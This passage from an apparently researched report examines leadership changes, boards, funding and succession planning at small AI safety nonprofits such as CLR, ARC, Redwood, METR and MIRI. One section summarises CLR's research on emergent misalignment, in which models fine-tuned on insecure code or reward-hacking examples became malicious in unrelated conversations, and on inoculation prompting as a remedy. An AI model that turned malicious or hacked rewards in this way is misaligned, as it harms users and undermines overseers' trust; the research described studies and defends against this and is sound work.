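After stepping down as CLR's director, Clifton worked there part-time, mainly to help with the transition. He also worked part-time at Polaris Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, where he led grantmaking on animal welfare and helped with grants related to AI. Polaris had not adopted his view of cluelessness. CLR depended on Polaris for part of its funding.

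### Taylor's departure

Taylor left at the end of August 2025 to become a researcher at Forethought. In *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025), she attributed the decision largely to ethical differences with CLR. She doesn't hold suffering-focused ethical views, which give special priority to preventing suffering, and she expected to do more good by working on other problems affecting the long-term future.

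She left because she thought other goals deserved more of her time, whereas Clifton still cared about reducing s-risks but doubted that anyone could tell how to do it. Her values may not have changed during her six months in the post. An organization with an unusual moral aim has fewer possible successors than its number of staff would suggest, because a capable researcher may be glad to work there for a few years without wanting to commit to the aim for longer.

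Taylor stayed until the summer fellowship ended. CLR then left the research director post empty. Niels Warncke leads empirical research, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), and DiGiovanni leads the main conceptual agenda. Cook has remained managing director.

The trustees signed the 2024 annual report on 29 October 2025, two months after Taylor left. Their account of the leadership change still described the new team as "extremely well-placed" and didn't mention that one of its two members had gone, so anyone who read only the trustees' report would have thought the handover was complete.

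The four people who have led CLR or its research since Clifton all started there as summer fellows, according to CLR's team page: DiGiovanni in 2020, Cook in 2021, Taylor in 2022 and Warncke in 2024. Fellows spend about two months on a research project with an experienced mentor. Intentionally or not, the fellowship had become CLR's main way of finding leaders. Warncke went from fellow to head of empirical research in little more than a year, which may reflect talent but also suggests that CLR had few senior people to choose from.

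### Research under the new leaders

CLR's best-known work of 2025 was on emergent misalignment. Researchers further trained language models on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could become malicious in unrelated conversations. Warncke was a lead author of the original paper, written with researchers at other organizations. CLR contributed to a second paper showing that training on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) could have the same effect. A case study found that the effect could arise even when the training examples contained no misbehavior.

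CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Researchers train the model with an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, so the model tends to connect the behavior with the instruction and is less likely to show it elsewhere. Anthropic found that the technique prevented misalignment caused by reward hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up the work on emergent misalignment, which is good evidence that CLR's research hadn't declined in quality. It is weaker evidence about the new leaders. The original paper appeared in February 2025, the month Cook and Taylor formally took over, so the researchers must have done most of the work under Clifton.

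The conceptual team concentrated on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. For example, two AI systems might agree that if negotiations fail, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé had written papers on the subject before the handover. By summer 2025, Taylor's agenda for measuring the traits of language models had grown into CLR's research on AI "personas", the broad patterns of behavior that models acquire in training. Both of CLR's main agendas built on the work of people who had given up leading it, and colleagues who already knew that work continued it.

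In 2025 CLR also pursued an agenda it called strategic readiness, which aimed to work out when an intervention would reduce s-risks and when it might backfire. This looks like a direct answer to Clifton's doubts, or at least an attempt to turn them into research questions. CLR planned to hire one researcher in 2026 to continue the agenda, but its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) named only two research streams, personas and safe Pareto improvements. CLR may still be studying the question, since it had mostly used this research to support the other two agendas.

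The empirical researchers listed five publications from the first half of 2026, including one led by another group, Truthful AI. They also supervised 15 people in an outside mentoring program and decided to narrow their focus to malevolent personas. On the conceptual side, CLR held a workshop in February on what to ask of AI companies, published a new research agenda in April, and began testing whether models would make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. It described progress there as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". By November 2026, Leskelä and Macé were no longer on the staff, and DiGiovanni was the only person left from the January 2025 conceptual team. Their reasons for leaving aren't public, so cluelessness may not have been a factor.

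### Cuts, money and the 2026 appeal

CLR cut community building most. In early 2024 it ran an introductory course with 23 participants, followed by a summer fellowship with 10 places. Late that year it scaled the work back, citing the change of leaders, a change of strategy and the end of temporary contracts. Cook's promotion also left the community team without its leader. CLR still ran the fellowship in 2025, but with four fellows, and said it had kept the group small to maintain the quality of mentoring. The 2026 fellowship had eight. Many of CLR's leaders had come from this program, so cutting it for long would have made the next succession harder.

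The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also planned to spend less in 2025. Its *2025 Budget* (2025) allowed £880,000 for employees, 30% less than the £1.26 million in the middle estimate of its *CLR Budget 2024* (2024). Total planned spending, excluding depreciation, fell from £2.1 million to £1.5 million. The departures of 2024 and 2025 probably explain more of this fall than a shortage of money does, because CLR budgeted for a surplus of nearly £480,000 in 2025 and held more than a year's spending in reserve.

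CLR's income was falling well before Clifton resigned. It dropped from £3.4 million in 2022 to £2.3 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Center on Long-term Risk* page. The financial effects of the leadership change are also harder to isolate because CLR's Swiss parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, began closing in 2024. The parent had been receiving some donations on CLR's behalf and passed money on to it during the closure.

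At the end of 2025, CLR asked donors for $400,000 to hire one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, pay for computing, and keep its reserves at 12 months of spending. By November 2026 it had filled similar posts. Vili Kohonen and Anton Gonzalvez-Hawthorne had joined the empirical team, Paul Knott was doing conceptual research, and Santeri Tani was managing the research community. These appointments suggest that CLR could afford to grow again, but don't show how much the appeal raised.

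Daniel Tan, whom CLR had hired from the 2025 fellowship, went on sabbatical in May 2026 to work at another organization, Arcadia Impact, and may stay there. In November CLR had nine staff, not counting affiliates, fellows and contractors, compared with the 17 employees it reported for 2024. The two figures may have been counted differently, but CLR is almost certainly smaller than it was under Clifton.

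### Former leaders on CLR's board

Clifton and Taylor, who each gave up leading CLR because they doubted its approach or didn't share its values, are now two of its six trustees. They joined the board after April 2026, when the official register listed neither of them.

Clifton hadn't changed his mind in the meantime. In September 2025 he and three coauthors, including DiGiovanni and Macé, published *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which explores whether people could set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In August 2026 he helped judge an essay competition for critics of the cluelessness argument. It drew 76 entries. Aldred and Tremlett reported in *Results* (2026) that the judges had found promising ideas but that "their minds have not been significantly changed". The judges included DiGiovanni, whose summary the entrants were attacking, so the result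 is better evidence of the judges' views than of whether the argument is right.

CLR benefits from having Clifton and Taylor on the board because they know its work well and are more likely than most trustees to ask whether a project might do harm. The risk is that trustees can change a charity's direction or shut it down, and two who doubt its approach or hold other priorities could tip a close vote. Clifton wrote when he left that he still wanted people working on s-risks to succeed by their own standards, and nothing suggests that he or Taylor has tried to steer CLR away from its mission.

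A change of belief need not lead to a departure. DiGiovanni shares much of Clifton's outlook but stayed, and now leads an agenda that CLR calls one of the most robust ways of preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. A researcher can study whether an intervention is robust without being sure of the answer, but the head of the organization has to ask donors for money on the assumption that it is robust.

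### Peter Eckersley and the AI Objectives Institute

Peter Eckersley had been chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. On *Peter Eckersley's homepage* he described himself as co-founder and chief scientist of the AI Objectives Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with AI and the transformation of capitalism. He died in September 2022, after a diagnosis that came too late for a handover. According to the obituary *Peter Eckersley (1979-2022)*, he was still writing code a month before his death.

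By March 2023 Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, had agreed to lead the institute, according to the IAPP's *AI Objectives Institute looks to course-correct AI development* (2023). Turan became its first president and chief executive, built a team and raised money, according to the Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan* page. Turan therefore wasn't a direct replacement for Eckersley, who had been the chief scientist, and it's unclear whether anyone took over Eckersley's scientific role.

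The institute kept its broad purpose. Its later fundraising page, *AI Objectives Institute*, still describes directing AI, markets and bureaucracies toward human interests, which is close to what Eckersley had wanted. In February 2023 it published a white paper with a research agenda. But Turan developed its best-known project, Talk to the City, a platform that helps officials understand what communities need. Eckersley's ideas were general enough for a successor to put them into practice in a new way. A narrower technical agenda, such as ARC's, would have been harder to continue without its author.

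Turan didn't stay long either and left in 2024 to become chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan* page. Colleen McKenzie later served as the institute's executive director. The institute also received its nonprofit status in 2024, so it changed leaders twice while still very young.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute faced the same kind of loss in 2024, when its founder and principal researcher, Abhishek Gupta, died. The colleague who took charge wrote that closing had at first seemed "the most straightforward option", but decided to continue because of the work and community the institute had built over seven years. The colleague promised to keep publishing its regular newsletter and to strengthen its finances. Both institutes carried on, but they are a biased sample because small groups that close after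 a founder's death often leave nobody to write about it.

### Epoch AI and the launch of Mechanize

Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, lost several senior people to a new company, Mechanize. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, launched it in April 2025 with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims eventually to automate all work. Some people in AI safety objected that researchers who had built their reputations at a nonprofit were now trying to speed up the technology they had studied.

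Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed, and Epoch went on publishing data and forecasts. Its reputation had already suffered in January 2025, after it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of mathematical ability, so it is hard to say how much further damage Mechanize did. It is also unclear whether Epoch lost any donors or other staff because of Mechanize.

Former colleagues who start a company can recruit with salaries and shares that a nonprofit can't match. Donors may also wonder whether their next grant will train staff for a business whose aims they oppose.

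### Tony Barrett's move to government

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) studies dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI. Tony Barrett, one of its co-founders, left in late 2024 for a US Department of Homeland Security center that assesses risks to critical infrastructure. GCRI's executive director wrote in its *2024 Annual Report* that the institute was ending the year with its "smallest team ever".

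Barrett's departure doesn't necessarily explain why GCRI shrank. He was only one person and left late in the year, and earlier departures or a lack of funds could also have reduced the team. The other co-founder, Seth Baum, remained in charge. Barrett may have stayed in contact with GCRI, as Christiano kept contributing to ARC's research while he was away, although ethics rules can limit what government employees do for former employers.

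### Warning time and disagreement

| Departure | Warning | Contact afterwards | Agreement with the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifton, CLR | About a year of internal discussion | Part-time work, joint papers, later a trustee | Shared the goal, doubted that anyone could pursue it reliably |
| Taylor, CLR | Public from the start that she might leave | Finished the summer program, later a trustee | Gave other goals priority |
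| Eckersley, AI Objectives Institute | One week | None | No known dispute |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI | Unclear | Unclear | Chose to speed up automation instead of studying it |
| Barrett, GCRI | Unclear | Possible, within government ethics rules | No known dispute |

The AI Objectives Institute had a new leader within six months of its founder's death, which came with almost no warning. CLR may have had a year to see Clifton's resignation coming, but it didn't settle who would lead its research until the second half of 2025. It first had to decide whether its mission still made sense, which an organization doesn't normally have to do when a founder dies. The institute's quick appointment didn't permanently settle its leadership either, and it was looking for another leader by 2024.

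Clifton could still help his successors, but he couldn't reassure donors, because his published reasons for leaving amounted to a case against funding CLR. The institute lost Eckersley's help when he died, but its fundraising page still mentions him as its founder. His reputation can still attract support, since donors have no reason to worry that he changed his mind about the work.

When a leader stops believing in the work, the board has to consider whether the leader is right as well as who should take over. CLR's board had formed its own view before it appointed Cook and Taylor, who both agreed with it. It was natural to appoint leaders who believed in the mission, but their confidence was therefore no evidence that Clifton was wrong.

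## How boards and funders shape a handover

CLR's board could replace Jesse Clifton with people who disagreed with him because it had the legal power to choose his successor and enough money to work out a new strategy. Every charity's board has the same legal power, but whether it has the money usually depends on a few funders. At a small AI safety nonprofit, the directors and funders often know the founder well.

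### What the law asks of directors

Directors of a US charity must inform themselves and use reasonable judgment (the duty of care) and put the charity's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). Staff and donors can rarely sue over a breach, so enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, who tend to concentrate on large cases. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year on reviews connected with OpenAI's restructuring, according to the OpenAI Foundation, but a research group with ten employees is unlikely to attract such attention.

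When a chief executive leaves, the board decides what the job requires, chooses a successor and sets the pay. The board doesn't legally have to advertise the job or interview more than one person. ARC has no voting members, so its directors also elect new directors. A founder who picks the first board can therefore influence who sits on it years later.

California, where ARC and Redwood are incorporated, limits paid staff and their relatives to 49% of a charity's directors. On a board of three, that allows only one paid employee. The rule may explain why Christiano took Hilton's place on ARC's board in 2026 instead of joining him.

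### The arithmetic of a three-person board

Dismissing a chief executive normally takes a majority vote of the board. If the chief executive is one of three directors and votes to stay, both of the others have to agree, so either can prevent the dismissal by hesitating. MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon, has no vote, and any three of its five directors could dismiss him. Two of the directors, Soares and Yudkowsky, would need only one more director's vote to replace him.

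ARC's board was even smaller when its founder, Christiano, left. In 2021 its members were Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey, according to tax filings republished by Siviq, a nonprofit data website. ARC counted all three as independent, even though Christiano worked there 60 hours a week, because he took no pay and the definition of independence depends largely on money. Karnofsky left in April 2023. At the end of that year, a few months before Christiano joined the government, Christiano and Dewey were the only voting directors, so neither could outvote the other.

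Five people served on the board during 2024, but only three had votes at the end of the year. The three were almost certainly Hilton, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin, who made up the board in 2026 until Christiano replaced Hilton. Christiano therefore gave up his vote while he was away, although he continued to do research with the team. But he and Dewey had been the only people who could elect new directors, so he probably helped choose some of the directors who later gave him his job back.

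ARC's board would have found it hard to refuse Christiano, and would probably have agreed even if it had doubts. He had founded the organization and written its agenda, and turning him down could have upset staff and donors. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted to refuse, and Hilton, the person with most reason to object, stayed on as his deputy.

A wide search would also have taken more time than the directors usually gave. ARC put its outside directors' work at an hour a week in 2021, half an hour in 2023 and a quarter of an hour in 2024, as Siviq shows. A quarter of an hour a week is 13 hours a year, and reading 40 applications for 15 minutes each would take 10 of those hours. Directors can put in more hours when they need a new leader, but in an ordinary year, directors who spend so little time on the job have to rely on the chief executive for most of what they know about the chief executive's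 performance.

ARC did have some safeguards. Its directors disclosed conflicts of interest every year, and an outside firm audited the accounts. The independent directors approved salary bands based on a survey of similar organizations, and Hilton got no raise when he was promoted from researcher to executive director.

### Overlapping boards

ARC's current board consists of Christiano, Shlegeris and Hoskin. Redwood's 2024 tax return lists Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and Ammon Bartram as its continuing directors, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* page. Two of the three are Redwood's current and former chief executives. METR's board includes Emma Abele, who used to run METR, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, another AI safety research group. MIRI's five-member board includes Soares, Yudkowsky and Edwin Evans.

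| Person | ARC | Redwood | METR | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Executive director, board member | Board member until June 2023 | Former board member | OpenAI Foundation board |
| Buck Shlegeris | Board member | CEO, board member | None | Former MIRI employee |
| Nate Thomas | None | Board chair | None | Has served as CEO of Constellation, where ARC is based |
| Holden Karnofsky | Board member until April 2023 | Board member until November 2023 | None | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy |
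| Ajeya Cotra | None | Board member until August 2024 | Technical staff | Formerly at Open Philanthropy |
| Kyle Scott | Treasurer | None | Secretary and treasurer in 2024 | None known |
| Adam Gleave | None | None | Board member | Boards of the Safe AI Forum and the London Initiative for Safe AI |

The overlap used to be greater. When Redwood Research advertised for its early staff, its board was Karnofsky, Christiano and Thomas. Karnofsky and Christiano together made up a majority of both Redwood's board and ARC's. In its 2021 tax return, ARC named Redwood as a related organization and reported sharing paid staff and premises with it. People from ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy also often worked in Constellation, which Redwood ran at the time.

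Shlegeris is now the only person known to sit on two of the four boards. He can vote on Christiano's job, but Christiano can no longer vote on his. This avoids having two leaders supervise each other when neither wants to challenge the other.

### The case for a board of colleagues

A board judging candidates for ARC's next research leader needs someone who can tell a promising approach from a hopeless one, and few professional trustees could do that. Shlegeris has worked on alignment at Redwood since mid-2021 and worked at MIRI before that, so he can form his own opinion of a candidate instead of relying on references.

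Directors who are the founder's colleagues can act quickly because they know which researchers might be willing to move, and those researchers know them. A founder may also be more willing to tell directors they already trust about plans to leave or doubts about the work, which gives the board more time to prepare. Outside directors would have to learn the field, and a group with five researchers may have little to offer them in return.

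Directors who share a founder's outlook may see the same strengths in a candidate as the founder does and miss the same faults. They are also likely to look for a successor among people they know. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because Redwood and ARC recruit from the same small pool of researchers. If a good candidate to lead ARC worked at Redwood, Shlegeris would owe loyalty to both organizations. He could abstain, but then Christiano and Hoskin would have to decide without the director who best understood the candidate's work.

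Christiano's seat at OpenAI gives ARC's board a similar problem. The board may have to decide whether the safety committee's work there, which he described as "important and challenging", takes too much of his time, and only two people can judge that independently. Adding two unpaid directors from outside the field would help with such decisions while keeping Shlegeris's expertise. No single outside director could then protect the chief executive from dismissal.

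### How concentrated the funding is

Much of the field's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its $160 million grant to Resolution was nearly three times the total that ARC and Redwood together took in from all sources from 2021 through 2024, which was about $56 million.

Separate donations can also come from the same fortune. Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in 2026, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which matched donations to MIRI, has a different main backer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund has typically given away tens of millions of dollars a year, so it could rescue a group of ARC's size but not one of the size Resolution plans to reach.

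METR has the widest range of funders of the organizations covered here. Its list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the technology founder Dylan Field, but not Coefficient Giving. It also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. These funders have different reasons for giving, so they are less likely to withdraw together if Barnes leaves. But METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, so it can't draw on the new wealth there.

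Suppose a nonprofit has just changed leaders and each of its funders has an 80% chance of renewing. With one funder, it has a 20% chance of losing all its income. With four equal funders who decide independently, that chance falls to

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%

A nonprofit with four funders has about an 18% chance of losing at least half its income, because two or more of them might refuse. Having more funders makes closure much less likely but does little to prevent a serious cut. Funders also talk to each other, and a refusal by the largest can worry the rest, so the true risk lies between that of relying on one funder and that of having four who decide independently.

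### Funders and the choice of leader

When a funder supplies most of a charity's money, its doubts about a candidate for leader can amount to a veto, even though it has no vote, because the charity might soon close without its support. Even without asking the funder, the board may guess that someone the funder already knows is a safer choice than a stranger.

Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, sat on the boards of both ARC and Redwood until 2023, and Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on Redwood's until August 2024. A director from the funder hears about a departure early and can tell the colleagues who decide on grants about the new leader. But that director has to do what is best for the charity while working for an organization that may decide to stop funding it. Karnofsky left Redwood's board in the same year that it had a new chief executive to supervise, so the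 board lost a link to its funder at about the time it might have been most useful. His reason for leaving isn't public.

Grantmakers say that they back people. Coefficient Giving, for example, has a policy of funding generously when it believes in a team. This makes sense if the leader is the best available evidence of what an organization will achieve. It also implies that the funder should reassess the organization if the leader leaves, since its original reason for giving may no longer hold.

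No grant to the five main organizations is publicly known to have depended on a named leader, or to have led to a formal review after one left. The Resolution grant comes closest, because Coefficient Giving described the recipient as an organization led by Geoffrey Irving, but the published conditions on part of the money concern hiring and computing. Grant agreements are usually private, so some may contain terms about leadership.

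Under a standard rule for US federal grants, a recipient needs approval if the lead researcher leaves the project for more than three months or cuts the time spent on it by a quarter. A private funder could ask for notice of a leader's departure and a conversation with the board, without reserving the right to cancel the grant. Cancellation would punish the staff for something they couldn't control, and the threat of it might persuade a tired founder to stay on in name only.

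### ARC's and Redwood's accounts

The figures below come from the two organizations' tax returns. ARC's results for 2022 follow from the yearly changes that Siviq gives for 2023.

| Year | ARC revenue | ARC spending | ARC net assets | Redwood revenue | Redwood spending | Redwood net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.48m | $0.15m | $0.32m | $13.90m | $2.34m | $11.56m |
| 2022 | $4.47m | $1.43m | $3.36m | $12.05m | $12.76m | $10.85m |
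| 2023 | $10.04m | $6.27m | $7.13m | $10.04m | $12.59m | $8.30m |
| 2024 | $5.22m | $9.05m | $3.30m | $0.02m | $2.92m | $6.50m |

ARC lost more than half its net assets in 2024, the year Christiano left, because it gave METR $4.48 million when METR finished spinning out that May. Without this transfer, its net assets would have grown by about $0.6 million. ARC's revenue also fell by almost half that year, but the fall is hard to interpret because the evaluations team had accounted for most of ARC's spending in 2023 and presumably for much of its fundraising.

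The theory team, which Hilton took over, grew. ARC doubled its spending on theoretical research from $0.94 million in 2023 to $1.88 million in 2024. It hired three full-time researchers and hosted about eight visitors in 2024, up from two and five in 2023, so the hiring pause it announced in January 2024 can't have lasted long or prevented much recruitment.

Redwood's accounts are even more misleading. It received $22,060 in 2024, the year after Shlegeris became chief executive, which looks like a complete loss of donors' confidence. But nonprofits normally record an unconditional grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it, even if the money is meant to last several years. A group that wins $9 million for three years and spends $3 million a year reports

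| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9m | $3m | $6m |
| 2 | $0 | $3m | $3m |
| 3 | $0 | $3m | $0 |

This group did what its funder wanted, although its revenue fell to nothing in the second year. Redwood may have been in a similar position, with a very small team and enough left from earlier grants that it didn't need to raise more. It had also considered closing, which would have been a reason not to ask for money. Coefficient Giving, its main funder, later recommended more than $70 million for Redwood, so it hadn't lost confidence in the organization for good.

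Redwood's spending fell by 77% in 2024, but the change of chief executive explains little of that. Four technical staff left between June and November 2023, after the research disappointments that Shlegeris and Greenblatt have described. Redwood also stopped paying for much of Constellation's work. In 2023, Redwood paid Thomas exactly eight months of a $275,000 salary and a related organization paid him about four months' worth, so he probably moved to Constellation's payroll around September.

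### How long reserves last

Reserves let a board look for a leader without first having to convince a funder that it has found one. The time they buy is

months available = reserves ÷ monthly spending

ARC had roughly $2.8 million in cash after unpaid bills, enough to fund its theory team and all of its overheads for 14 months. Those cost about $2.4 million, or $200,000 a month. ARC's net assets of $3.30 million would have covered about 16 months, but it couldn't have spent all of them. At ARC's total 2024 rate of spending, its net assets would have lasted little more than four months, but that total included the transfer to METR and months of evaluations work that ARC no longer does.

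Suppose the board takes six months to find a leader, the funder wants to see six months of the new leader's work, and the decision on the next grant takes another four months. The organization then needs enough money for 16 months if it has no other income. ARC would have run short just before the funder decided. Redwood had enough for about 27 months at its 2024 rate of spending, so it could have waited almost a year longer. MIRI's reserves would also have been enough.

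METR had less time when Abele went on leave in February 2025. Its net assets of $5.4 million at the end of 2024 would cover about eight months at the $8.2 million it reported spending that year, or closer to five if most of that spending came after the spin-out in May. METR may have been expecting other grants, including later payments from the Audacious Project, so it wasn't necessarily in financial difficulty. But a board with reserves that small has a strong reason to choose a leader whom donors already trust, and Barnes was available immediately.

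## Succession practices and what AI safety organizations lack

Financial reserves give a board time to find a new leader. A succession plan is a written arrangement for replacing a leader after an expected or sudden departure. It can also establish who signs the payroll the day after the leader leaves and record the reasons behind a line of research, which reserves don't do. Some parts of a good plan take a day or two to prepare, while others take weeks of a small group's research time every year.

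### Preparing for a sudden absence

The easiest tool to prepare is an emergency plan, which need only be a few pages long. It names an acting leader and a second choice, and sets out what the acting leader may decide without the board. It also lists who can approve payments, who holds the passwords for the bank, payroll, email and cloud computing accounts, when the next grant reports are due, and who will tell staff and funders. A group that tests AI companies' unreleased models would also need a second person with access to each company's systems. Someone can write a first version in two or three days, starting from free templates such as those in the Kansas City Fed's *Nonprofit Succession Toolkit*. The plan protects formal authority and access to accounts, which a group can lose overnight. The AI Objectives Institute had a week between Peter Eckersley's diagnosis and his death, too little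 time to work all this out from scratch.

A deputy will do better as acting leader after some practice with real authority, which means controlling a budget, hiring people and settling some questions without asking the chief executive. One check is whether the leader can take a month off without phone calls from the office. *Daring to Lead 2011* (Cornelius, Moyers and Bell, 2011) surveyed more than 3,000 nonprofit executives in the United States. Of these, 81% had a colleague they trusted to make important decisions without consulting them, but only 31% were explicitly mentoring a staff member. Many organizations may therefore have someone who could fill in for a month but nobody the leader is preparing for the job.

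Preparation of that kind can take years. *Making Founder Successions Work* (Tuomala, Yeh and Milway, 2018), a study by the consultancy Bridgespan, describes how the founder of BELL, an education charity, gave Tiffany Cooper Gueye harder and harder assignments. He promoted her to run field operations and introduced her to the board and funders. She later led BELL for eight years. In a group of five researchers, a full-time deputy would take a large share of the payroll, so the job usually has to go to someone who also does research. The leader also has to accept decisions they would have made differently. METR benefited from this kind of preparation in 2024, when Emma Abele took over after working beside Beth Barnes for a year.

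### Preserving the research and the funders' trust

General advice for charities deals mostly with management and fundraising, so research groups need to supplement it, for instance with a written record of why they expect each project to work, what result would make them stop, what they have already tried, and where staff disagree with the founder. Failed approaches deserve the most space because papers seldom report them, and a successor who doesn't know about them may spend months repeating them. The record may work best if a colleague writes it and the founder corrects it, because the mistakes show which parts of the founder's thinking nobody else has understood.

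This tool is probably the most demanding for a small group, since it takes time from every researcher. It protects the agenda but only some of the tacit knowledge. A written standard such as ARC's sampling benchmark can, however, replace some of the founder's judgment.

Funders take time to trust a new leader. Tuomala and colleagues suggest that the successor should take over staff and board management at once, while the founder introduces the successor to donors over a longer period. At the Drucker Institute, which applies the management ideas of Peter Drucker, founding director Rick Wartzman kept talking to donors after he stepped down but included his successor, Zach First, in the conversations.

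A small AI safety group can start building funders' trust in someone besides the founder earlier and with fewer resources, because it may have only two or three grantmakers to win over. A second staff member can join the calls, write some of the reports and answer technical questions years before anyone plans to leave. The founder then has less control over what funders hear. METR's president, Chris Painter, already serves as its second public representative.

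### Choosing a successor and handing over

In a board-run search, the directors decide what the organization will need over the next few years, write the job description, interview several candidates and choose the successor. An interim leader can run the organization during the search. The main benefit is that the successor owes the job to the board and not to the founder. The main drawback is that it takes up the directors' time, which at ARC came to 15 minutes a week each in 2024. Tuomala and colleagues advise charities to set money aside for a search firm, a coach, severance pay and a period of double salaries.

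A search can end with an internal appointment. Tuomala and colleagues report that internal successors are far less likely to fail in their first three years, although an earlier Bridgespan survey found that nonprofits filled only 30% of senior posts from within. When the founder of Citizen Schools, another education charity, stepped down in 2014, he wanted its president, Emily McCann, to succeed him. She had a young family and doubted that she could match his constant travel. The board hired an outsider, who resigned after 19 months, and McCann then took the job on her own terms. The board might have avoided the outside hire by asking her earlier which parts of the job she would need to change.

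At an AI safety group, a good researcher may refuse to become chief executive because of the fundraising and administration, but accept if someone else does most of that work.

During an overlap period, the outgoing and incoming leaders attend the same meetings and go through unfinished decisions together. This helps the organization keep the outgoing leader's tacit knowledge and personal contacts. MIRI paid its chief executive $241,531 in 2024, so paying a second one at the same rate for three months would cost about $60,000. Jesse Clifton stayed at CLR part-time after he resigned, so his successors could still ask him about the research. The departing chief executive of Citizen Schools offered to stay for six months, and the board hired a coach to help him and McCann deal with any resentment before she took charge.

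An overlap can also weaken the successor. At Right To Play, an international children's charity, founder Johann Koss and his successor, Kevin Frey, had offices side by side. Staff found this confusing, and Koss slipped back into his old role when people came to see him. The chair persuaded him to come in less often and give up the office. Wartzman kept more distance from the start, working remotely and visiting about once every six to eight weeks.

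The last step is to publish an account of the change. It should state when the new leader takes over, who now decides what, what the founder will still do, and as much of the reason as the people involved are willing to share. Writing it takes a few hours and helps keep the trust of donors and job applicants, who may otherwise assume the worst or contact the wrong person. METR apparently didn't announce Barnes's return to the top job, so an outsider would have had to compare old and new web pages to notice it.

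### When it helps to keep the founder involved

Consultants often tell charities to make a clean break with a founder. To test that advice, Tuomala and colleagues took a random sample of 2,000 US nonprofits founded after 1975 with revenue above $3 million. Of these, 106 had passed from a founder to a successor between 2009 and 2015. They also ran a survey covering 202 founder transitions and interviewed 49 people at 31 organizations.

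In the survey, 24% of founders had left involuntarily, 31% had made an amicable clean break, and 45% had kept some role. The best results came when the founder stayed on to help a successor from inside the organization. The study also covered chief executives who had served for more than ten years but weren't founders.

| Outcome | Founder stayed, internal successor | All other founder transitions | Long-serving non-founder stayed | Long-serving non-founder didn't stay |
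|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew faster than in a control group | 47% | 39% | 39% | 24% |
| Successor lasted more than three years | 73% | 65% | 80% | 64% |
| Organization called the transition successful | 88% | 69% | 87% | 67% |

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of the founder staying. The "all other" group includes every founder forced out by a board, and those transitions were the least likely to succeed. Founders also tend to stay when they get on well with the board and the successor, and those organizations would probably have done better even if the founder had left.

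The samples are also small. If the revenue figures come from the 106 cases in the tax filings and these split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points could easily be chance. The 19-point gap in reported success is too large to be chance, but it depends on organizations' opinions of their own decisions. Long-serving chief executives who weren't founders were at least as useful when they stayed, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from experience and contacts rather than from being a founder.

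The founder's role after a leadership change seems to matter. Survey answers about whether founders had a positive effect in each kind of work varied with the position the founders held.

| Founder's work after the handover | As board member | As adviser or consultant | As staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | 82% | 96% | 79% |
| Mentoring the successor | 58% | 75% | 80% |
| Setting strategy | 74% | 67% | 36% |
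| Program work | 47% | 69% | 67% |

For a research group, program work is research. Based on these figures, a founder who wants to keep doing research should do it as an adviser or employee and leave strategy to the successor and the board. Some of these categories must have had few respondents, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Wendy Kopp, the founder of Teach For America, became its board chair when she left to run a sister organization. She hoped to mentor the two insiders who replaced her, but found that she was now their boss and risked overshadowing them whenever she asserted herself. Malo Bourgon could have faced the same difficulty at MIRI, where Nate Soares kept his board seat.

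Right To Play dealt with the problem through a written agreement, nicknamed the "Magna Carta", that covered a two-year transition. Koss and Frey worked on it with outside advisers. Frey managed the staff, while Koss looked after relationships with funders and influential partners and contributed to strategy. If they disagreed, the board chair would try to settle it, then the board's personnel committee, and finally the whole board. Koss said no dispute ever got that far. MIRI's 2023 announcement included no such procedure.

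Such an agreement would take a few meetings to write and would mainly protect the successor's authority. At a research group, it could also cover who owns unfinished papers and whether the founder may recruit former colleagues. Christiano's return to ARC is a reason to cover whether the founder can have the job back and who would decide.

### Founder's syndrome

Writers on nonprofits call a founder's difficulty in giving up control "founder's syndrome". *Avoiding founder's syndrome through good governance* (Kislenko and Barr, 2025) lists signs such as centralized decisions, high staff turnover, a circle of people who never disagree with the founder, and resistance to succession planning. Some founders let the board commission a plan and then ignore it. A board chair who was trying to replace a founder of more than 20 years recalled that he had expected directors to "just rubber-stamp it all".

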